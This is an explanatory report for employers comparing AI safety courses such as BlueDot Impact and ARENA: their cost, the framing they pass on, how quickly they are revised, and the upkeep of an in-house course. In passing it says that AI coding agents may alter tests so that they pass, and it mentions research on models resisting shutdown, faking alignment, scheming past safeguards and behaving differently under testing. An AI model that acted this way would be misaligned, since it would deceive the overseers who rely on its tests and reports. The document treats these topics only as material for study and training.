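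These sums leave out the wait for ARENA to begin, which counts against the outside course, and the chance to meet people there, which counts in its favour. When ARENA asked participants in its eighth run what was the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of the 26 mentioned personal connections in the field. Someone who moves from another industry to a ten-person organisation may have few other ways to meet researchers who work elsewhere.

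The employer could also reuse ARENA's exercises instead of writing the whole course itself. If a senior colleague spends three weeks choosing exercises and adding a few based on the team's own code, C falls from £40,000 to £12,000. Training five hires in-house would then cost £45,000, which is £17,500 less than sending them to ARENA, and the employer would break even at three hires a year.

Below that number, a course hardly makes sense. An employer with one new evals engineer could assign the evals exercises during the engineer's first two weeks. This would take 1.3 weeks of study plus an hour a day of a senior colleague's help, and would cost about £3,900, compared with £10,000 for four weeks at ARENA.

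BlueDot's courses are harder to replace in-house for less money because they are so short. Thirty hours of a new hire's time costs about £1,900, so sending five people costs around £9,400. That would pay for less than two and a half weeks of a senior colleague's time to choose the readings, write the discussion plans and lead every session, and the new hires would still have to do the reading.

An employer that hires 50 people a year would spend about £94,000 on the same course. If it could cut the course to 15 hours by dropping the career planning and the subjects its staff already know, it would save £47,000 a year, enough to pay for nearly 12 weeks of the senior colleague's time.

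## Whose view of the problem do new hires take in?

A new hire who takes an outside course picks up its facts and also its framing, meaning which problems, arguments and research agendas it presents as central. Newcomers have trouble noticing this framing because they don't yet know what the organisers left out.

Nobody appears to have tested whether BlueDot's courses or ARENA narrow what people think. But some employers would disagree with the choices behind these courses, and people at many organisations have learned from similar reading lists. An employer that knows those choices can correct for them in a few hours.

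### How organisers shape a course

The order of topics suggests which ones matter most. Participants in BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course begin with the difficulty of building AI that does what its developers want and don't reach coups and pandemics until Unit 5. They could easily come to see a model with the wrong goals as the main danger and human misuse as a secondary one, even if no reading argued for that ranking.

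The time given to each topic has a similar effect. In its course outline, BlueDot Impact allots two hours and 50 minutes in Unit 6 to choosing a focus and writing a plan, slightly more than it allots to evals or to interpretability.

Organisers also decide which critics people will read. BlueDot Impact's core list includes one essay against interpretability and an interview with Neel Nanda. In what appears to be the same interview, Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. Four of the five optional readings are also sceptical, but BlueDot Impact found in 2024 interviews that few participants did the optional readings. Most people therefore probably read one or two critics, depending on whether Nanda counts as one, instead of five or six.

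Facilitators influence what a group takes from the readings. For an earlier version of the course, BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?* promised them a step-by-step guide to each unit and two weeks of training focused on running discussions, not on knowledge of AI safety. In August 2026 Chris Strahle, who facilitates for BlueDot Impact, advised new facilitators to write out the "correct" answer to each exercise beforehand (the quotation marks are Strahle's). Having an answer ready makes it easier for a facilitator to challenge weak reasoning, but the group might also drift towards that answer, especially if members see the facilitator as an expert.

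BlueDot has been open about much of its framing. In AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, the page for an earlier five-day course, it told applicants that it focused mainly on catastrophic risks from future AI systems and didn't cover every risk or ethical concern. In 2025, BlueDot Impact explained that it had interviewed more than 50 AI safety experts before planning its current courses, and had settled on "defence in depth". This means stacking several independent safeguards so that one can work when another fails. BlueDot listed five:

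- preventing the training of dangerous models
- detecting dangerous abilities
- constraining what models can do
- helping society withstand attacks
- adapting to life with AGI

BlueDot acknowledged that people disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous, but wrote that the debate should be about how thick each layer is, not whether we need it. People who think that restrictions on training do more harm than good, or that nothing short of a halt would work, disagree with the list of layers itself. Because BlueDot chose its experts from the AI safety community, it probably heard more about disagreements within the field than about objections from outside.

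### Three curricula compared

The differences are easier to see beside two other curricula, the reading group run by the MIT student group MAIA and Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which Redwood used in a strategy fellowship and published in 2026.

| | BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | MAIA, summer 2026 | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 hours | Eight weekly meetings, no work outside them | Four weeks of up to eight hours |
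| First topic | Why safe AI is hard to build | How fast AI is improving | When powerful AI will arrive, and how suddenly |
| Main dangers | Models with the wrong goals, then misuse and gradual disempowerment | Models that learn or hide the wrong goals, then misuse and gradual disempowerment | AI that schemes to take over |
| Methods with their own session | Training, evals, interpretability | Control and oversight; interpretability and evals | Control |
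| Governance | Companies' own safety policies | One week, including liability law and export controls | One week on decisions inside companies and governments |
| Critics | One essay against interpretability, more as optional reading | The case against relying on interpretability | An optional rebuttal of one argument for scheming |
| No session on | Forecasting, government policy | Defences against misuse | Interpretability, training methods |

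BlueDot covers some of these subjects in its AGI Strategy course, so someone who takes only the technical course will hear little about how soon dangerous AI might arrive or what governments could do about it.

The Redwood list has the narrowest focus. Its author wrote that it reflected "my opinionated views of the field" and favoured ideas that the author and their colleagues regularly use. A whole week covers AI control, a main area of Redwood's research. Fellows also have to estimate the probability that advanced models will scheme, first from the arguments in one long report and then from everything they know. The exercise requires them to take scheming seriously, though they can answer that it's very unlikely.

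MAIA spends a week on inner alignment, which BlueDot covers within a broader unit. Three of the four core readings in MAIA's *Week 3* come from Anthropic, one of them written with Redwood. Participants have to assess why standard safety training may fail to remove deception, though it would be more neutral to ask how often it fails.

In MAIA's *Week 4*, participants learn why instrumental convergence is central to worries about advanced AI. They also learn the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Philosophers have challenged the argument that instrumental convergence would lead to an AI takeover, but none of the week's 24 readings is mainly a rebuttal of instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis.

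MAIA's *Week 6*, on interpretability, is more balanced. By the end, participants should be able to give the strongest case both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI.

BlueDot and MAIA seem more willing to assign criticism of a research method than criticism of the arguments for catastrophe. A new hire may therefore be good at arguing about whether interpretability works but have little practice arguing about whether the danger it addresses is real. BlueDot has begun to fill this gap in its AGI Strategy course, where a recent outline includes a lesson called "Examining the objections".

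All three curricula draw on a similar literature. Each includes an essay on AI-enabled coups, as core reading at BlueDot and extra reading at MAIA and Redwood. None has a session on discrimination, privacy or job losses, which many people outside the field would list among the main problems with AI. An employer that switched from one curriculum to another would change the emphasis but keep many of the same assumptions.

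Boaz Barak's course at Harvard concentrates on measurement and scale, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Barak observed that AI researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, but that safety is often harder to measure because it involves worst cases and interactions between many people and systems. A new hire from that course might first ask how to measure a risk, while one from Redwood's fellowship might first ask how a scheming model would get around the safeguards.

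ARENA shapes new hires' view of the problem mostly through the methods it teaches, because people tend to use the methods they have practised. An ARENA graduate asked to find out whether a model is hiding something may start by training a probe on the model's internal activity. It might be simpler to give the model the same task twice, once with signs that someone is watching and once without, and compare what it does.

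### Why an employer might worry

An employer can usually correct one employee's mistaken assumption, but if everyone in the field learned it, there may be nobody to notice. Suppose five organisations each have a 30% chance of overlooking an important risk. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If they all rely on one reading list that has a 30% chance of leaving the risk out, and nobody looks any further, the chance is 30%. The true figure must be somewhere in between, because staff read other things and argue with people who took other courses.

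BlueDot's reading list seems to have spread widely, most obviously among local groups. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, told participants in its fellowship that their readings were "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. When MATS wrote its own strategy curriculum, it assumed the average scholar had already taken the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course. MATS also wanted scholars to discover the blind spots and biases in their research strategy, so it evidently didn't expect an introductory course to be enough.

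An employer with a different theory of the problem would have to undo some of this. Suppose a team thinks the most urgent danger is criminals using AI to break into computer systems, and it hires someone whose course spent weeks on deceptive models. When the manager asks for a new eval idea, the hire suggests a test for hidden goals. The manager then has to explain the team's priorities to someone who has learned good arguments for working on hidden goals and few for the team's view. A hire with no opinion would be easier to persuade but less able to spot a mistake in the team's reasoning.

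Some critics reject much more of the usual framing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and a growing share of ordinary jobs to consist of controlling AI. They argue that this view "leads to fundamentally different conclusions about mitigations" than treating AI as humanlike. If they are right, a new hire who has learned to think mainly about takeover will often look for the wrong safeguards.

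Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI risk in general, not about BlueDot. There seems to be little public criticism of BlueDot's own framing. The closest is feedback from some participants, who told BlueDot in 2024 that the long-term risks sounded like science fiction and that current problems deserved more attention.

### What BlueDot gains from its courses

BlueDot Impact describes its technical course as part of "a talent pipeline, not just a course". BlueDot looks for promising participants during the course, introduces people to hiring managers, and offers grants to those who want to build something. In 2025, it advertised for specialists who would each find the gaps in a field, recruit people to fill them, train those people and place them in jobs.

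A participant who hopes for a grant or an introduction has a reason to seem convinced. BlueDot Impact aims to move people into the field, so it also has a reason to choose readings that make the work feel urgent. Its AGI Strategy course page addresses people who don't think the companies building AGI have a serious plan, so it advertises a view that participants are supposed to examine.

None of this proves that grants or job placements have changed any of the readings. BlueDot's staff may simply believe what they teach and want more people to work on AI safety. But employers should know that the people who choose the readings benefit when participants accept the argument.

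A new hire who joins BlueDot's online community may make useful contacts but may also hear about a better job, which gives employers another, more practical reason for concern. The community shares job leads every day. Ang (2026), in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, told readers that the course materials are free online and that they are really applying for access to a community of more than 8,000 people.

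### Why a shared framing can help

People need to understand each other's terms before they can disagree usefully. One participant told BlueDot Impact that the course was like learning a language, with the readings as vocabulary lists and the discussions as speaking practice. With a shared vocabulary, an evals researcher at one organisation can tell a control researcher at another why their safeguard would fail without first defining terms. But someone can learn what "scheming" means without concluding that it is likely. Teaching this vocabulary is a good reason to use an outside course, but it doesn't justify accepting the course's priorities without question.

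Live discussion also gives people a chance to object. In the 2024 interviews, participants said they went to the sessions partly to hear other views. One of their two favourite activities was arguing in pairs over statements they agreed or disagreed with. They also praised facilitators who asked them whether they believed what AI companies were saying. A new hire who is given only the materials may therefore be more exposed to the framing than one who takes the course.

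Still, everyone in those discussions had applied for a course on AI alignment. More of them probably disagreed about which risks were worst and what to do than doubted that the field was worthwhile. BlueDot is aware of the problem. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, discussed echo chambers and elitism in AI safety with Li-Lian Ang, a product manager at BlueDot, in *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025). Haimes had worked for BlueDot as a facilitator and recommended its course, so this was a friendly conversation.

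The same episode shows that BlueDot's framing varies. Ang discussed three main threats: weaker human oversight in dangerous situations such as fast-moving wars, terrorism with weapons such as engineered diseases, and the concentration of wealth and power. People could cause all of these with AI that did exactly what they asked, whereas the technical course begins with AI that fails to do what people ask. Two employees who took different BlueDot courses might therefore disagree about the main danger.

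An employer's own course wouldn't be neutral either. Redwood's list is an example, since its author openly chose the topics partly for their relevance to Redwood's work. A small research group can reasonably do this, because its staff need to know why it made the bets it did.

In-house bias is more worrying at a company that sells AI, because its staff decide whether its models are safe enough to release, and it loses money when they decide against it. BlueDot Impact assigns AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies, alongside a reading on the companies' safety policies in its unit on how companies test their models. It has also assigned an essay called "It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically" in a unit on the race to AGI, which few companies would probably give their own new hires.

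BlueDot's readings show some company influence, though. In one lesson on training methods, two of the three core readings are research agendas from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those companies do a large share of the research, so leaving them out would make the course worse. But a new hire at either company would get its view of the problem from both the course and their employer.

### Do the courses change what people think?

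There is very little evidence on whose view of the problem new hires take in. One participant wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the interpretability unit had changed what they were working on. A BlueDot course may also have influenced the 20 people in its 2022 follow-up who entered the field without having planned to. These cases suggest that a course can change what people do, but they don't show that people came to think alike.

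The 2024 interviews weakly suggest the opposite. Equal numbers of participants complained that the course focused too much on near-term risks and that it focused too much on long-term ones. One person thought it was too positive about AI, and another too negative. So at least some people finished the teaching without agreeing on what mattered most. But BlueDot Impact didn't report how many people it interviewed, and the people who had dropped out didn't reply, so anyone who left because they rejected the framing would be missing. Complaints from both sides also don't show that the course is balanced, because the participants were a selected group.

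BlueDot could test how its course changes participants' views by asking them before and after to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and rank the likely causes. Suppose three participants start with estimates of 1%, 10% and 40%. If they finish at 20%, 25% and 30%, they have become more worried on average and their views have converged. If they finish at 10%, 30% and 60%, they have become more worried but disagree at least as much as before. An employer concerned about uniform thinking should worry more about the first result.

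Even that wouldn't settle the matter, because people who learn the same facts should sometimes come to agree. BlueDot would need a comparison group that spent the same hours on a different reading list. If each group moved towards the view presented in its own readings, the choice of readings would be the likely cause.

### How to correct a borrowed framing

Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* that anyone may adapt BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion plans, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't present the result as an official BlueDot course. Landes names workplace groups among the likely users. BlueDot doesn't usually run courses inside companies, so an employer would need its own facilitator, but BlueDot's materials for training one are also public.

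The simplest change is to pair a reading with a good reply. An older BlueDot Impact course paired Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, with Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Both writers take the danger seriously, so an employer that wants a wider range could pair Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment might be hard with *AI as Normal Technology*. The employer should make both readings compulsory, because few people do the optional ones.

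Debates can help new hires who have already made up their minds. In BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a four-day experiment in Berkeley that ended on 3 September 2026, 24 people, some of whom already worked in the field, read primary sources and then debated positions the organisers had assigned. An employer could run a similar debate in an hour by asking a new hire who worries about scheming to argue that the team should work on misuse, and a colleague to argue the reverse.

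Redwood's author also suggested checking how the predictions in each reading have fared against recent evidence. This works well for someone who doesn't yet feel qualified to dispute a theory, because they can still look up what a writer expected to happen by 2026 and see whether it did.

An employer could also hold a session on where it disagrees with the course. Before hearing the team's views, the new hire could write down three claims that the readings took for granted. A manager could then explain which of those claims the team rejects and how that affects its projects. If the manager does all the talking, the new hire may swap BlueDot's framing for the employer's, so the team should also invite a colleague who thinks its strategy is wrong.

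ARENA graduates need a correction that involves code. Their first assignment could be to answer one question with two methods, such as a probe and a test of the model's behaviour, then recommend one of the methods to the team. If the simpler method works just as well, they will see that in their own results.

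## How quickly do the courses catch up with research?

ARENA has turned new research into exercises within about two months of publication, but it has taken around a year to add other topics it already wanted to cover. Its updates come in bursts, so what graduates have learned depends a good deal on when they attended. BlueDot can revise its courses more easily, because replacing a reading takes less work than writing and testing code, but it doesn't appear to publish when it added each reading.

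### ARENA's syllabus from 2023 to early 2026

ARENA's second run, in May and June 2023, had 24 days of material before the final projects: five on the basics, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training at scale (training large models across many chips). Participants gave the training-at-scale chapter a median score of 5 out of 10 for structure. Some wanted to build things from first principles instead of using software libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to drop the chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

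ARENA added its evals week in the fourth run, in September 2024, explaining that evals had become a crucial part of AI safety and that it knew of no high-quality teaching materials on them. The new week was rough at first, and participants who filled in a feedback form complained most often about bugs in the code.

ARENA's published lists of topics for interpretability, reinforcement learning and evals were the same in January 2026 as in September 2024, even though ARENA warned that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". It may still have improved individual exercises in that time.

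### The 2026 expansion

ARENA's seventh run ended on 6 February 2026. Three weeks later, McDougall released eight new exercise sets, part of what ARENA called its biggest expansion ever.

Three of the sets are about interpretability. In one, learners train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect true statements and deception. ARENA had taught probes since at least 2024, so this set expands an old topic. Another covers attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal parts influence each other as it produces an answer. Learners write code to calculate these influences and remove the minor ones, then switch to a public library that does the same.

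The third interpretability set covers activation oracles, which are language models trained to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests one on a model trained to play Taboo, in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the secret word.

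The other five sets make up a new chapter called Alignment Science. According to McDougall's *New ARENA material* (2026), the first set covers emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Learners work with small models that have this flaw. In one exercise, they work out why an attempt to control such a model's behaviour failed.

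In another set, learners re-examine experiments in which models resisted being shut down or pretended to share their developers' goals. They change the set-up to see whether the behaviour has a more innocent explanation, such as the model being confused. BlueDot's participants read about one such re-examination, and ARENA's now carry one out. The remaining sets cover models' written reasoning, shifts in a model's personality, and AI agents that question another model to bring out bad behaviour.

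ARENA also prepared two additions for its eighth run, in May and June 2026. David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote exercises on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, wrote the material on AI control.

McDougall designed each of the eight sets to take one or two days, so together they take eight to 16 days. ARENA's three compulsory teaching weeks have only 15 days, and earlier material already filled them, so nobody could do everything in one run. An employer shouldn't assume that a graduate of the eighth run has built an attribution graph, even though the topic is on the syllabus.

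### How long new topics take to arrive

The revision lag is the time between a result's publication and its appearance in a course. The table gives this lag for research results and tools with a known release date. For three other topics, the lag starts when ARENA said it wanted to cover them.

| Topic | Counting from | Until | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | Anthropic's release, January 2026 | Exercises released, February 2026 | 1–2 months |
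| Activation oracles | Paper, December 2025 | Exercises released, February 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Inspect | AISI's release, May 2024 | Taught, September 2024 | About 4 months |
| Emergent misalignment | First paper, 2025 | Exercises released, February 2026 | 2–14 months |
| AI control | ARENA's plans, mid-2025 | Taught, June 2026 | About a year |
| RLVR | ARENA's plans for reasoning models, mid-2025 | Taught, June 2026 | About a year |
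| Scalable oversight | ARENA's plans, 2023 | Participants still asking for it, June 2026 | About three years so far |

Petri is Anthropic's tool for having one AI model test another's behaviour. Version 2.0, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* dates to January 2026, added ways to make the tests more realistic, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested and may behave differently. ARENA's learners build a small version of Petri that includes a check for this.

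ARENA's course material must lag research on AI control and RLVR by more than a year, since research on both existed before ARENA listed control and the training of reasoning models as planned additions in 2025.

The taught programme adds to the delay. The exercises on activation oracles were public at the end of February, but ARENA first taught them in the week of 1 June. A new hire who worked through the public materials in March would have learned the technique before the bootcamp taught it.

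However, a course that adopts new research early may teach methods whose flaws are still being found. In June 2026, the month ARENA first taught activation oracles, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identified problems with the standard way of training them, including weaknesses in one of the main datasets. It also described how tests of these oracles can mislead. An oracle might use a model's internal activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then answer from that text. The oracle would appear to have uncovered the model's hidden thoughts, even though anyone who had read the text could have given the same answer.

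Someone who took the bootcamp that month would still know how to feed a model's activations into an oracle, but might trust the answers too much. A manager could correct this by assigning the newer paper, if someone on the team knew about it.

### Why some topics arrive sooner than others

McDougall writes in *How ARENA course material gets made* that he looks for a subject that researchers are actively working on, that teaches both theory and coding, and that doesn't need much computing power. He also prefers to start from someone else's code. For three exercise sets, he reproduced most of the main results in one intense weekend each, then turned his notes and code into exercises.

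Activation oracles fit this method well because they already had a public demonstration notebook, which ARENA's exercises follow closely. Petri was also convenient because learners can build a simple version with Inspect, which ARENA already taught.

RLVR costs more to teach because learners have to train a model, not just examine one. That may partly explain the delay, though ARENA hasn't said so. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted ARENA to cover scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) more, especially in the projects at the end of the course. They held off writing full exercises on several other subfields because they wanted to work with experts first. They also worried that good teaching materials might help people make AI more capable instead of safer.

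Because ARENA prefers active research, it tends to choose the subjects that will date fastest. McDougall decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for finding which parts of a model produce an answer, partly because few people were still working on it. By the same standard, some of the 2026 exercises could look like poor choices in two years. The chapter on building a transformer has lasted much longer because almost everything else in the course depends on it.

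### What participants still wanted in mid-2026

After the eighth run, participants most often asked for agentic coding workflows, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight, and more depth on AI control. ARENA also received requests for material on jailbreaks, debate, evals inspired by cognitive science, and model organisms (models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it).

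These requests came from people who had just taken the latest version of the course. Some of the requested subjects are new, but red teaming and scalable oversight are not. ARENA had time to teach those two but used it for other material.

One participant asked whether ARENA should give less weight to interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person and nine of the 26 chose that week as their favourite. But O'Rourke and McDougall had a similar concern in 2023, when they wrote that the course could be "a lot more balanced". Interpretability and transformers then took up eight of the 24 teaching days, or a third. They now take up one of the four teaching weeks, so ARENA has already made some of the change the participant suggested.

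### Which exercises are still worth coding by hand?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an employer might wonder why a new hire should spend a day writing a transformer. ARENA used to advise learners not to use AI coding assistants, because working out details such as the multiplications inside attention helped them understand it. McDougall has since partly changed his mind, and now suggests that more people use AI to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

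He still thinks the exercises offer something that a paper and a coding agent don't. ARENA has checked that the code runs, put the steps in a sensible order, and explained how each method fits into the wider field. The exercises also teach learners to be suspicious of an agent's work. An AI agent can quickly write a decent first version of an experiment and its tests, but when asked to improve the code, it may change the tests so that they pass.

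A sharper criticism comes from *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA. It mainly argues that the exercises are small and have a known right answer, whereas researchers must decide what to test, how to set up the computers and when to stop. It proposes making the existing exercises an entry requirement and replacing the teaching weeks with four one-week research projects. Participants could first take a week on modern research tools, including AI coding agents.

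A former participant who had gone on to MATS agreed, commenting on the proposal that most of the really valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises hadn't noticeably improved their research. They thought agentic coding had made many of the details in the notebooks safe to ignore. But they considered the material on how transformers work and parts of the interpretability chapter far more important than the rest.

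Hindmarch replied that research projects would be a good addition but a poor replacement. Many people struggle to finish ARENA's material alone, so a programme that required it might get few applicants. Another commenter expected participants to arrive out of practice and lose hours to software problems in each one-week project. Staff at ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, pointed out that their participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills. Participants gave this rating at the end of the course, so it doesn't measure whether the skills were useful in a job.

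The two sides disagree more about how many exercises people need than about the exercises themselves. The proposer had seen only two of the five large notebooks offered at the end of the interpretability week, but could still help participants with the others after skimming the opening of each. A new hire could probably do the same.

The exercises most worth doing by hand are those where a mistake still produces a believable result. For example, a new hire who has left out a transformer's causal mask is more likely to spot that mistake in an AI agent's code. Writing the PPO update by hand has a similar benefit, since an error there may only make a reinforcement learning agent learn a little worse. Little is lost if an AI writes the code that draws a graph or loads a dataset, as long as someone checks that the graph or data is right.

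For the rest of the exercises, an employer could have the new hire ask an AI agent to write the solution, then look for errors in it and design a test that would expose them. That is closer to what they will do at work, and it gives them some of the practice with coding agents that ARENA's participants asked for.

### How BlueDot has revised its courses

Richard Ngo's original curriculum dates from 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and archived copies are still available. Its age matters more for some subjects than others. Outer and inner alignment are on MAIA's 2026 reading list, and an explanation from 2021 can introduce them well. But a new hire who relied on the 2021 curriculum would learn nothing about emergent misalignment or testing today's AI agents.

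Some of BlueDot's later revisions changed only how it taught. For example, it switched discussions to set activities and, in 2024, tried to get more people to finish their projects. A newer version of the course may therefore teach better without covering newer research.

BlueDot made larger changes in 2025, when it planned new courses around defence in depth. It cut its governance course from 12 weeks to five. The technical course now has six units instead of eight weekly sessions, and the project has become a separate course. Shorter courses give BlueDot less material to keep up to date, but they have little room for additions, so a new reading usually has to replace an old one.

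BlueDot has more chances to make such changes than ARENA because it runs courses monthly, while ARENA's runs start several months apart. Swapping a reading also needs no new code. Even a small group can keep a reading list current, as MAIA has done. By the end of the interpretability week in its summer 2026 course, MAIA expected participants to be able to describe what attribution graphs, linear probes and natural language autoencoders reveal about a model. Students at one university were thus covering some of the same topics that ARENA had added or expanded that year, though they only read about them.

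An employer can check how current a BlueDot unit is by looking at the dates of its core readings. If the newest is over a year old, a unit on a fast-moving subject such as evals needs a more recent reading added, though a unit on the basic arguments for AI risk may not.

### Who does the updating

ARENA depends on a few people who also have other work. McDougall, who wrote the eight new sets, works at Google DeepMind and said in February 2026 that he wouldn't write more in the short to medium term. He hoped someone else would write exercises on model organisms. Quarel and Hindmarch wrote their additions while helping to run the bootcamp.

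ARENA doesn't appear to have announced the full-time content developer it hoped to hire in 2026, and its staff list for the eighth run includes nobody in that job. Without a full-time developer, the syllabus could easily go another year with few changes.

Smaller details also go out of date. In its call for applicants to the eighth run, ARENA still promised to teach people to use "GPT-3 and 4" to speed up their learning, though both models were years old by then. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier call and does no harm, but outdated material can be left in an exercise in the same way.

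Employers that keep their own copy have to do some of the updating themselves. Someone who copied ARENA's files in January 2026 and never updated them would have none of the eight new sets. Saved links can also go out of date. ARENA moved its exercises to a new website in 2026 and no longer updates the old pages, but they still work, so a new hire who follows an old link from a colleague may not know that a newer version exists.

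Old code also stops working when software libraries change or companies withdraw the models that an exercise relies on. A new hire could lose a day trying to fix an error that ARENA has already corrected. An employer can avoid this by linking to ARENA's current version and keeping its own additions in separate files, so that ARENA's updates don't overwrite them.

### The upkeep of an in-house course

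Around 15 people wrote the curriculum for Iliad's alignment course, the Intensive, each covering their own speciality. The first group, in April 2026, had only about 16 participants. Few employers could use that many writers, but they wouldn't need to cover as much.

Borrowing a reading list takes less effort, but still a fair amount. A course in Christchurch, New Zealand, used BlueDot's materials for eight weekly sessions with around nine people. *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew* puts the work at about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A second round should take less time, but someone still has to check whether each reading is worth keeping.

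An in-house coding course needs more regular work. Suppose an employer has five sets of exercises and replaces two of them each year. A researcher might reproduce a paper's main results in two long days, as McDougall did, and need another five to write and test the exercises, so the two new sets would take 14 days. Fixing broken code for one day each quarter would bring the total to 18 days a year. The five days are a guess, and someone writing exercises for the first time might need twice as long.

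An employer that used ARENA's exercises could skip the 14 days of writing, but would have to wait for ARENA to cover each new topic. It would still need to run the exercises before a new hire arrived to check that they still work, and to look for newer papers that contradict them. AI agents can reduce the work of repairing broken exercises, but a person should check that the agent fixed the exercise and didn't just loosen its tests.

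An employer can teach new hires its own research before publishing it. If an interpretability team discovers on Monday that its probes respond to a sentence's length rather than its truth, a colleague can turn that into an exercise on Tuesday. ARENA would have to wait for the team to publish, and would then need at least a month or two to write the exercise.
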